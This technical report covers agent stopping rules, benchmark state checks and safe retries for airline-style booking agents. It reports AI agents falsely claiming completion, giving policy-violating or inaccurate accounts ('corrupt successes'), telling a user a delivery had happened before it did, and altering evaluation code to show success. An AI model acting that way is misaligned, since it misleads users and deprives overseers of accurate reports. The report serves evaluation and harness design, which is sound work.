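| GPT-6 Astra, after format correction | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always tagged the wrong stage in the middle of a task, but most of those errors wouldn't have ended a run. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed, and the other 10–18% claimed completion. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, this implies a false "completed" in roughly 8–17% of mid-task messages, which is far too often for a harness that stops at the first such tag.

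GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error. It always reported its stage correctly mid-task, but after completion it often reported an earlier stage. A harness waiting for its "completed" tag would therefore tend to stop too late. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate mid-task than after completion, so the pattern isn't limited to one company's models.

Some of Astra's errors may be reasonable caution. Of its 135 messages after completion, 18 followed a transfer to a human, and 42 came before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved. Astra didn't report completion in any of these 60, but it did in 65 of the remaining 75. An agent can't see the customer's phone, so it makes sense to wait for the customer to confirm that it works. The researchers identified these confirmations by searching for words such as "fixed", so the split is approximate, and it doesn't prove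 that caution was the cause.

The benchmark also has a version without a customer, in which the model ends the run by calling done(). In one run, a GPT model had to get a connection to at least 200 Mbps, but it called done() after measuring 27.5 Mbps. In this version, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. These scores alone don't show how many runs ended with a false claim.

### What the format correction shows

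GPT-6 Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its tagged replies in JSON, a format for structured data, so the program that reads the tags rejected them. Wang and colleagues therefore also extracted the message from each wrapper and ran the same program on it. Without this correction, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 0% at every stage.

The corrected score of 100% is based on the stage the model chose, regardless of whether it followed the required format. This score is relevant to a developer who wants to know whether Astra can judge its progress. If the developer's harness uses the strict reader, the 0% score is more relevant because the harness would have received no valid tags.

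Developers can add the same extraction step to a harness, but they should set the extraction rule before testing. Otherwise they could keep loosening it until a favoured model passed.

The correction also makes the four rows of the table harder to compare, because only two use the strict reader. The models ran with different reasoning settings too, and the 88.9% figure comes from just 36 messages. The fall from 88.9% to 48.1% is therefore weak evidence that newer models are getting worse at recognising completion.

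Of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks, four included the tag in at most 10.1% of their messages. A harness that relies on tags therefore also needs a rule for messages without one.

### Asking again

Asking the model again whether it has finished can recover a missing report, but it does little to correct a false one. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues asked models to report the stage again after they had reported completion while work remained. All 820 answers repeated the false claim. When the researchers removed the earlier tag from the conversation, at most 0.6% of any model's answers were correct.

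A reminder is more likely to work if it contains new information. "The refund record is missing" gives the agent something to act on, whereas "Are you sure?" leaves it to reconsider the same transcript.

Models also claim completion more often when the remaining work belongs to someone else. The researchers removed the tool for an unfinished step and added a note assigning the step to another system. The rate of false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean they had nothing left to do. An airline agent that passes a refund to another department could make the same false claim, so its harness should have separate statuses for "my part is done" and "the task is done".

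### Letting the harness decide

The harness can instead read the environment state and end the run only when the task's conditions hold. Wang and colleagues replayed 336 recorded runs to compare this approach with a rule that ended the run when the model reported completion or left out a required tag.

The model's signal ended 114 runs correctly, cut off 62 because of a missing tag, and ended 8 on a false claim of completion. When the harness ended the runs instead, 164 ended correctly, so 50 of the 70 runs that the signal had cut short went on to finish. The agents' actions were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stopping rule. Most of the benefit came from letting runs continue after a missing tag rather than from rejecting false claims.

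In a larger experiment, the rules affected what the agents did next. Eight models each attempted 12 two-step tasks six times under each of four arrangements, making 2,304 runs in total. The second step needed an identifier produced by the first, and the simulated environment rejected invalid calls. The environment also determined whether the task had succeeded, regardless of what the model reported.

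| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Ended by a missing tag | Ended by a false "completed" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports its stage with a tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Model stops calling tools | 53.8% | – | – | 45.5% |
| Harness decides, first wording | 40.8% | – | – | 59.0% |
| Harness decides, second wording | 81.1% | – | – | 18.6% |

A run stalled when the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add. When the harness controlled the run, it replied that the task wasn't complete and told the agent to continue. The second wording of this reply also let the agent use default values for missing details, as the simulated user's messages did when the model's signal controlled the run.

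The 40.3-point gap between 40.8% and 81.1% is the difference between the two wordings of the harness's message, so it doesn't measure the benefit of taking the decision away from the model. With the first wording, the harness eliminated false stops, but agents completed no more tasks than under the tag arrangement, and fewer than under the one that relied on tool calls.

With the second wording, the harness's completion rate was 27.3 points higher than that of the arrangement based on tool calls. This comparison doesn't isolate the stopping rule either, because the source of the follow-up message also changed. Of the two arrangements based on the model's signal, only one included instructions about tags, so they differed in more than the signal. Their results varied widely between models. One Qwen model completed 2 of 72 tasks with tags and 51 without, while another completed 50 with tags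 and 32 without.

The wording that worked best could also be dangerous, because an agent that fills in a missing card number could refund $686 to the wrong person. Default values are fine for the length of a meeting, but for payments the harness should let the agent stop and ask.

Code that decides whether to end the run by checking the state must also be written for each kind of task. Wang and colleagues conclude that a harness should check the model's report against independent state where available, rather than rely on the report alone.

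### Harnesses that refuse a stop

Coding agents are well suited to automatic checks because many projects already have tests. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary Claude Code loop ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task. A developer can override that judgment with a stop hook, a script that runs each time the agent finishes responding. The script might run the project's tests and keep the agent from stopping if any fail. Claude Code then gives the agent the script's error message and lets it continue.

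Anthropic also lets developers attach a script to the agent's task list, so the agent can't mark an item complete until the tests pass. This addresses the weakness in OpenDev's to-do check, at least for work that a test can measure.

Goal loops need less setup. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and the agent works until it is met. In Claude Code, a separate, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. That model can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that can be shown to be met in Claude's output. This kind of goal loop therefore still relies on a model's judgement, though not that of the model doing the work.

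OpenAI's Codex gained a similar feature in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes it as a loop that continues until Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model must compare the goal with evidence such as test results and changed files before declaring the goal complete. In one example, the goal is to cut a web service's response time to below 120 milliseconds without breaking its correctness tests. Cutting the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds isn't enough, and neither is reaching the target with failing tests. If the speed test can't run, Codex should report that instead of claiming success.

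### When the test can never pass

A harness that refuses every stop until a test passes will keep the agent running forever if the test can't pass. Suppose the test for the airline's agent requires a refund record, but the fare rules forbid the refund. The agent may read the rules, correctly decide to stop, and be sent back to work each time. An impossible test also gives the agent a reason to cheat by changing the test or creating a false record. Anthropic recommends adding constraints to a goal, such as a ban on modifying other test files.

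In July 2025, Anthropic's documentation told developers to check a flag to keep Claude Code from running indefinitely. The flag shows that a stop hook, a script that can block the agent from stopping, has already sent the agent back to work. If the script allows the stop whenever the flag is set, it blocks only the first attempt, and the agent can stop on its next even if the tests still fail.

Claude Code now overrides a stop hook that has refused to let the agent stop eight times in a row. But according to Anthropic's hooks reference, the count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that reruns the failing test after every refusal would never reach eight. Codex has a similar gap, because it holds back the next automatic turn only when the agent has made no tool call. Both rules catch only agents that keep replying without calling tools, so they miss an agent that keeps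 working on an impossible task.

Claude Code's goal loops can end with a verdict of "impossible". Stop hooks can return the same verdict only if they use a model to make a single judgement from the information it receives. Anthropic also offers an experimental hook that starts a subagent to inspect files and run tests. This hook is the best able to discover that a test can never pass, but it can't return "impossible".

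A stop hook can also interrupt an agent that has paused for a good reason. The hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding, including when the agent has asked the user a question. If the agent asks which card should receive the refund, a hook that checks only for the refund record would send the agent back to work before the user answers.

An endless run needs a limit that doesn't depend on the test or the model. For a goal in Claude Code, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". But the evaluating model decides from the conversation whether 20 turns have passed, so the clause isn't a strict limit. That model may also record the goal as achieved when the agent has only run out of turns. A spending limit in the harness would be more reliable.

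When a goal in OpenAI's Codex reaches its budget, the agent summarises its progress and what blocked it, and the goal's status becomes "budget-limited" rather than "complete". Similarly, after two or three refusals, the airline's harness could end the run, record that the refund check still fails, and pass the case to staff.

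## How do evaluations check the final state, and when is that check wrong?

A harness that refuses to let an agent stop until a state check passes depends on the check being right. Researchers have learned most about such checks from benchmarks, where they control the outside system and can write down the right answer in advance. A benchmark normally checks a run in four steps:

1. **Reset.** The test software loads a fixed copy of the environment, such as an airline database that contains the customer's old booking.
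2. **Run.** The agent works on the task until something ends the run.
3. **Read.** The software reads the final state from the database, files or web server, ignoring the agent's account of it.
4. **Compare.** It compares that state with the goal and scores the run.

The reset matters because leftovers from one run can affect the next. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier runs. If an earlier run had issued the $686 refund and nobody had reset the database, an agent that did nothing could appear to have issued it.

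### The scoring rule in τ-bench

The customer-service tests in this report go back to a rule from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. Each run gets a score of

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the goal database. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. A run that fails on either scores zero.

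In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right card, and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up anything and word its messages freely.

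This comparison works only if the task has exactly one correct final state. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card in each run, and a correct refund could fail the check. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 agent and examined the tasks with low success rates.

To build the goal database, τ-bench resets the environment and applies a list of correct actions. It reads the agent's database before the reset, so its own score is unaffected. But it never restores what the agent left behind, so a program that reads the database later finds the correct solution, whatever the agent did. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports this error in its own test software. Replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3%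 to 65.5%. It also changed which agent ranked first, because the error had inflated some agents' scores more than others.

### Full matches and assertions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers more ways to define success, five in all: a database match, assertions about the final state, required information, plain-language statements about the conversation, and required actions. The airline and retail tasks still need both the database match and the required information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). The telecom tasks use only assertions, such as "the phone has a connection".

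A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each fault has a function that creates it, a function that repairs it and an assertion that tests the repair. The program confirms that each task stays unsolved until every repair is made, so no task starts out solved.

An assertion accepts any final state that satisfies it, so a task can have more than one correct ending. But it checks only what it specifies. An agent that restored the connection and also moved the customer to a more expensive plan would pass unless another assertion covered the plan. A full database match would catch the change of plan, but it would also reject a valid final state that the task's author hadn't thought of.

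*ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld's 750 tasks, each with hand-written assertions about the final database. Some of these assertions check that the agent didn't change records it had no reason to touch.

Benchmarks for agents that use websites or whole computers check many kinds of state. WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) explains that WebArena's checks read the final state through the site's programming interface, database queries or page elements. For a purchase, the check confirms that the order exists, because a confirmation page alone doesn't prove that it does. OSWorld covers a full operating system, and its scripts inspect files, settings, databases and parts of the screen.

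A revised version, WebArena Verified, uses recorded network traffic to check some tasks. In preliminary tests for *Environment Maps* (2026), custom checks in the older style passed some runs with formatting errors or invented answers. But browser traffic is a poor basis for comparing an agent that uses a browser with one that calls the site's programming interface. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) therefore kept the older checks of answers and website state when it compared the two.

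### Scores in late 2026

The best agents now pass most of the older computer-use tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the top agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

On the harder OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they are not the percentage of tasks completed. Small gaps between models also mean little, because scores for the same model differ by source. Yutori gives GPT-5.6 Sol 62.7%, while OpenAI reports 65.7%.

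Customer-service benchmarks have become harder too. τ³-bench, which Barres says was released in March 2026, adds voice calls and searches of company documents. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says the release also corrects the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and that many of the corrections came from outside users. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes a benchmark from the software company Salesforce where the best model scored 96% on easy tasks and 66% on hard ones.

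### A check for the flight example

The code below checks the airline task from earlier sections. "Before" and "after" are copies of the database from the start and end of the run. R1 is the customer's reservation, F1 the old flight, F2 the new one and C1 the customer's card.

```python
def task_done(before, after):
    # Right booking changed
    booking = after["reservations"].get("R1")
    if booking is None or booking["flight"] != "F2":
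        return False

    # Refund recorded once
    new = [k for k in after["refunds"] if k not in before["refunds"]]
    if len(new) != 1:
        return False
    if after["refunds"][new[0]] != {
            "reservation": "R1", "amount": 686, "card": "C1"}:
        return False

    # Nothing else altered
    rest = deepcopy(after)
    rest["reservations"]["R1"]["flight"] = "F1"
    del rest["refunds"][new[0]]
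    return rest == before
```

The last part takes a copy of the final database, undoes the two permitted changes and compares the result with the starting database. If the agent had also cancelled another customer's seat, the two databases would differ and the run would fail.

The code is too strict for most real booking systems. Moving a passenger frees a seat on F1 and takes one on F2, so if the database stores seat counts, every correct run would fail. The developer also has to permit one more free seat on F1 and one fewer on F2, and should permit no other seat changes. If the code ignored the seat table, it would miss an agent that also held a seat on a third flight.

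A developer can test the check by giving it a correct run and several altered ones, such as a run with a second refund or the wrong card. The check should pass only the correct run. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides* (2026) tested its check this way before studying damaged databases, planting known damage in every database system and requiring the check to detect it.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applied the same method to published benchmarks. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, the run still passed, because AppWorld's tests matched each request to its recipient but didn't count the requests.

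Abrich tried repeating the last change in 16 groups of tasks. In five groups this altered the data further, and the tests missed the extra change in two of them. Adding one line per group to count the new records, like the test of `len(new)` above, caught all six duplicates and still passed all six correct runs. The mistake is realistic, since AppWorld's own test agents sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs.

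The tests were much better at detecting unfinished work. They rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out a step or changed a value. But Abrich designed the altered runs after reading the tests' code, so these figures don't show how often the tests miss such errors in practice.

WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, had a related fault. A script in the web page recorded whether the agent had changed a field it should have left alone, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. When the check ran only after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs with an extra field filled in. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for old desktop software, compares database snapshots from before and after the run instead of relying on the page.

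### Passing an agent that does nothing

If the fare rules forbid a refund, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that reads the rules and refuses the refund will pass the check, but so will an agent that crashes before reading anything.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks were deliberately impossible. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did.

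Airline scores are hard to interpret because 38% of the tasks (19 of 50) require no change. An agent that passed 30 tasks could have completed anywhere from 11 to 30 of the 31 that do require one. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would solve this, as would publishing the score of an agent that does nothing.

Checking only the final database state also passes some agents that failed. An agent that promises a forbidden refund but never issues it leaves the database unchanged, so it passes unless the check also examines what the agent told the customer.

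Checking a reply for required words is a weak test, since "I can't refund $686" and "I have refunded $686" both contain the amount. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks by printing the entire database, because the printout would always include the expected text. Under their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of rules for test designers, text checks should handle negation and not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. State checks should use a goal complex enough that trivial changes won't reach it.

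### Failing a correct run

A state check can also reject a good solution. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem in tau2-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the check because the final state didn't match the expected one, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer.

Whether the check was wrong depends on what it was meant to measure. The customer got a better result, but an airline might not want its agent to look for gaps in its rules. The test's author should decide in advance whether using the loophole counts as success, then either accept the final state it produces or close the loophole in the policy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the goal include every state that a successful agent could reach.

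Many wrong failures happen simply because the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL, some answer keys required the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbade it, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Pass^5 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task.

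Those figures imply that pass^5 on the removed tasks was about 1.6%, since the average of 1.6% and 40.0% is 20.8%. This is consistent with the tasks being broken. But the researchers had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing those would raise the average even if some were merely difficult. They guarded against this by checking each task by hand. Cuadron and colleagues, who corrected the benchmark for their SABER tests, had also found many of the same faults.

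A check can also become wrong after publication. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because real websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. *UI-CUBE* (2025) avoids relying on page layouts, which can change, by reading the application's stored data directly.

Even maintained benchmarks need many corrections. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 command-line tasks in May 2026. Most of the agents it retested scored higher, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. After people reviewed failed runs from a 165-task version of WebArena, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reported in October 2026 a consistent gap between measured and actual performance.

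### Passing a run that broke the rules

An agent can reach the right final state in an unacceptable way. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent could return an item without getting the customer's explicit consent and still score 1.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a corrupt success. They tested three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 compare each transcript with the company's policy and the task's correct answer. To count as clean, a successful run also had to meet six conditions:

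- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It took the actions it claimed to have taken.
- It reported prices and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

Each condition scores 0 or 1, and Cao and colleagues multiply the original score by all six, so one violation reduces the run's score to zero. The table shows success rates before and after this stricter scoring.

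| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and setting. On the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi on the original score, but Kimi did better once violations were also counted.

It is hard to tell from the range how serious the violations were. In the airline successes, only 24–35% of violations were actions that broke the policy. More than half were inaccurate statements, such as an invented rule, a wrong price or a claim about an action that never took place. The scoring counts a misquoted fee the same as an unauthorised refund, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

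The labels seem fairly reliable. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% of them. But that review covered only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

The same review found faults in the benchmark. In some tasks, a plain-language criterion accepted an alternative solution that the database match rejected. The simulated customer also sometimes approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. If the action was wrong, the run could pass by accident.

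### Full marks for a false report

An agent may mislead the user along the way even when the work ends well. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which one AI agent built training tasks for another. In one task, the agent in training had to deliver some audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery.

In two runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. It apologised for the error in one run, but in the other it falsely told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both runs, the agent later obtained permission, delivered the clips correctly and received the full reward.

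The check confirmed that the agent had chosen the right clips, held a valid delivery receipt and changed nothing else. It didn't cover the transcript, so it couldn't distinguish the honest report from the false one. That difference matters to a customer who reads "your refund is on its way" and closes the chat, even if the refund goes through an hour later.

This kind of scoring affects what the agent learns because the training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets full marks, as happened in the recorded runs of this task, the rewards do not favour honest attempts over dishonest ones. If other attempts fail, training reinforces both successful runs, including the false claim as well as the useful work.

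Huang and colleagues present this as a single case and don't estimate how often it happens. They also found a task in which an agent that made no tool calls got 20% of the reward, because the database already contained a record that earned credit.

Their system tries to catch such faults by having another agent review each task and its check before training. In one file-management task, the agent had to archive certain files before deleting them. The reviewer found that a run could pass even if it created an extra archive. The revised check compared the whole final file system with the expected one. It also read the history of actions, because the final files alone don't show whether the agent deleted any file before archiving it.

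### Should a grader look at the steps?

Anthropic advises test designers to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". It reasons that agents often find valid methods the designer hadn't expected, so a test that requires particular tool calls in a particular order fails good runs. For example, the airline's agent could read the fare rules before or after looking up the reservation, and neither order is better. Checking the final database is also fast and gives the same result every time, whereas people may disagree about whether a conversation went well.

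Kirgis and colleagues argue that graders should read the record of the run as well as check the final state, because a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An unexpected shortcut may stop working when the environment changes, and a harmful step that made no difference in a simulation could matter in a real company. This is their response to the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that succeeds by such a shortcut has still shown that it can succeed.

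Their evidence from τ-bench supports part of this case. On 13 airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar pass^5 scores. Reading the transcripts showed why the agents failed, which a single score can't show. But an improper refund or upgrade changes the database, so a correct state check should fail those runs too. Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for checking steps, because the violations they found were in runs that had passed the state check.

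Agents may also tamper with the grader. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describing agents that changed the evaluation code so that it reported success no matter how badly they had done.

Salesforce's benchmark checks both the result and the steps. A run passes only if the agent used the right tools and values in the required order, reached the right final state, avoided forbidden actions and changed nothing else. In one task, the agent must look up a marketing campaign's identifier before retrieving the campaign's results. The benchmark checks the identifier and the order of the calls, so an agent can't pass by guessing.

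Test designers can resolve much of this disagreement by separating the company's rules from their own idea of the best way to do the task. Requiring the agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund doesn't exclude any acceptable solution, because the airline would reject a refund without that step. But requiring it to look up the flight before looking up the fare rules would exclude good solutions for no benefit. Even Anthropic's example of a refund test requires an identity check and limits the refund amount, in addition to checking the final state.

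A sensible test for the airline would combine the code above with a few rules about the run. The customer must agree before the agent changes the flight, and the agent must not say the refund exists before the airline has recorded it. The test should report rule violations separately from the state check, so the airline can distinguish an agent that leaves the wrong booking from one that gets the booking right but misleads the customer.

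## How can a live system confirm that a booking exists?

A live airline can write down what each request should achieve before the agent acts, and look up the result afterwards. Unlike a benchmark, it has no ready-made answer key and can't reset its database after each run, so a mistaken refund stays paid until somebody recovers it.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes this problem in computer networks, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program on A reads the file from disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program on B writes it to another disk. Even if the network delivers every packet correctly, the copy can be wrong because a disk returned bad data or a program made a mistake while moving the data through memory.

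Their solution is to check the finished copy. B reads the file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) and sends it to A. A compares it with the original's checksum and declares the transfer complete only if the two match. If they don't, A can start again. Two or more failures on the same file suggest that part of the system needs repair.

A fault at M.I.T. shows why the final check matters. The network checked packets each time they passed between gateways, the computers that joined its local networks, so programmers assumed their data was safe. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. This damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

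An acknowledgement can show that a request arrived without showing that it was carried out. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified senders when a message reached the target computer. This was of little use to applications, because the computer could still fail before acting on the message. They needed a reply from the target application itself, stating whether it had acted. Likewise, when a payment service replies "accepted", the airline knows only that its request has arrived.

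Saltzer and colleagues still consider checks along the way useful. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 500 messages arrives complete less than 1% of the time, so a program that checked only at the end would usually have to resend the whole file many times. Similarly, a better model or refund tool makes failures rarer, but the airline still has to check the result.

### From request to message

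Suppose the customer's ticket on flight F1 cost $1,240 and a seat on F2 costs $554, so the airline owes $686. The software around the agent can handle the change as follows:

1. The customer approves the change. The software saves the required end state: passenger P1 on flight F2 on 14 March at $554, with one refund of $686 to card C1.
2. The software creates one identifier for the flight change and another for the refund, and stores both.
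3. The agent calls the tools, and the software attaches the stored identifiers.
4. The software records each response as a success, a refusal or unknown.
5. With a separate query, the software reads the reservation and the refund from the system of record, the database that the airline itself relies on.
6. It compares every field with the saved end state.
7. It fills in a message to the customer from the records it has just read.

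The model handles the conversation and chooses the tools, but it doesn't decide whether the change happened. The harness should hold back any claim of completion until step 7.

The figures in step 1 should come from the booking system's quote, not from the model. *Order Changes*, by Duffel, a company that connects travel sellers to airlines, describes two calls for changing a flight. The first creates a pending change that lists the new price, any penalty and the difference. The booking changes only when the second call confirms it. The pending change also shows whether a refund goes to the original payment method or becomes a voucher. The software should compare this too, because a customer promised $686 on a card may not want a voucher.

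The comparison can't catch a mistake in the end state. If the agent misunderstood the date and the customer approved it without reading, the software will confirm the booking even though it is for the wrong flight.

### A key that makes a retry harmless

Each identifier in step 2 is an idempotency key. *Idempotent requests*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, explains how these keys work. When a request arrives with a new key, Stripe carries it out and saves the response. If the same request arrives again with the same key, Stripe returns the saved response without repeating the action. If the key is the same but the amount or another detail has changed, Stripe returns an error. The airline can therefore send the $686 refund request five times with the same key, and the refund will be paid only once.

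Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, according to its *Advanced error handling*. Once a key is deleted, a retry could pay the refund again. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened to the original request.

The software should hold the key because models don't always reuse it, which risks a double refund. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a tool call had timed out. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly all 40 times.

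*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a rounded time. This avoids relying on the model, but a retry that falls into the next time interval gets a new key and loses the protection against duplicate bookings. It is safer to create the key once, store it with the customer's request and use it for every attempt.

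### When no answer arrives

If the refund call times out, the payment service may never have received it, may have paid and lost the reply, or may still be working on it. The software should record the outcome as unknown. If it records a failure, the agent may pay twice, and if it records a success, the customer may never get the money.

Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests*, which covers flights, hotels and cars, warns that a booking may exist and the traveller may have been charged even when no response arrives. Expedia Group's *Common error responses* advises companies to expect server errors on up to 5–6% of booking calls, so a company making 1,000 such calls a day could have up to 50 or 60 unknown outcomes to resolve. Duffel's *We've fixed creating orders involving American Airlines and United's "regional carriers"* describes a past fault in which Duffel often created the booking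 with the airline but returned an error.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services, including billing and email, and made calls fail in controlled ways to test how agents respond. The table shows how often four models caused a duplicate action, first when most tools didn't accept keys and then when all of them did.

| What went wrong | Duplicates, few tools accept keys | Duplicates, all tools accept keys |
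|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action took effect, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The request took effect after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Strong models handle a lost reply well because they check the records before trying again. Across six strong models, 0.5% of lost replies led to a duplicate. But Li had instructed the models to perform every action exactly once, and without that sentence the weaker models made many more duplicates.

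Checking the records can't distinguish a lost request from one still in progress, and Li proves that more checking can't fix this. Suppose a refund request times out, and the service will either never pay or pay δ seconds later. Every query returns the same result in both cases until the payment appears in the records. To guarantee that a lost refund is completed, the agent must resend the request within some time T if no payment has appeared. If δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the delay before new records become visible, the agent also resends a refund that is still in progress, and the customer receives both.

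A known limit on processing time would solve the problem. If a request can stay in progress for at most Δ seconds and the records lag by λ seconds, the software can wait Δ + λ seconds before trusting an empty result. With a 90-second limit and a 120-second lag, the wait is 210 seconds. In Li's tests, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate. Nearly all had allowed for the lag in the records but not for the time the request might take.

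Long waits are also a poor substitute for keys. When Li varied delays between 40 seconds and two hours, software that assumed delays would not exceed one hour produced exactly one action in 84% of runs, and runs lasted 50 minutes on average. When every tool accepted keys, agents produced exactly one action in 92% of runs, in under a minute. Most of the remaining failures came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

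Developers should also check whether the libraries they use retry automatically. When Li added a common type of retry that resends failed calls without telling the model, the share of runs with exactly one action fell from 72% to 50%. Such retries are safe only if they use the same key as the original call.

### What the query returns

For the flight example, step 5 needs one short query:

```sql
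SELECT b.passenger, b.flight, b.flight_date, b.price, b.status,
       r.id AS refund_id, r.amount, r.card, r.status AS refund_status
FROM bookings AS b
LEFT JOIN refunds AS r
  ON r.booking_id = b.id
 AND r.created_at >= :started
 AND r.status <> 'failed'
WHERE b.id = 'R1';
```

`:started` is the time when the software saved the end state. The `LEFT JOIN` returns the reservation with empty refund columns if no refund exists, and returns two rows if there are two refunds. The query searches by reservation because a duplicate refund may have a different key. For a new booking, it should search by passenger, flight and date, because a search by booking number would miss a second booking with a different number.

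| Result | What the records show | What to tell the customer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | One row, and every field matches | "You're booked on F2 on 14 March. We've issued a $686 refund to your card, but it may take days to arrive." | Close the request |
| Pending | The change is missing, and a request may still be in progress | "We've requested the change but can't confirm it yet. Please don't book again." | Query again, up to a time limit |
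| Absent | F1 and no refund, after a final refusal or the end of the processing limit | "The change didn't go through. You're still booked on F1." | Fix the cause and retry, or hand over |
| Duplicated | Two refunds | "You're booked on F2. We issued your refund twice, and our staff will contact you." | Block further calls and hand over |
| Partly done | F2 but no refund | "You're booked on F2. We haven't issued your refund yet." | Complete the refund with its stored key |

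If the records show the wrong passenger, date or card, the software should send the case to staff instead of trying to correct it.

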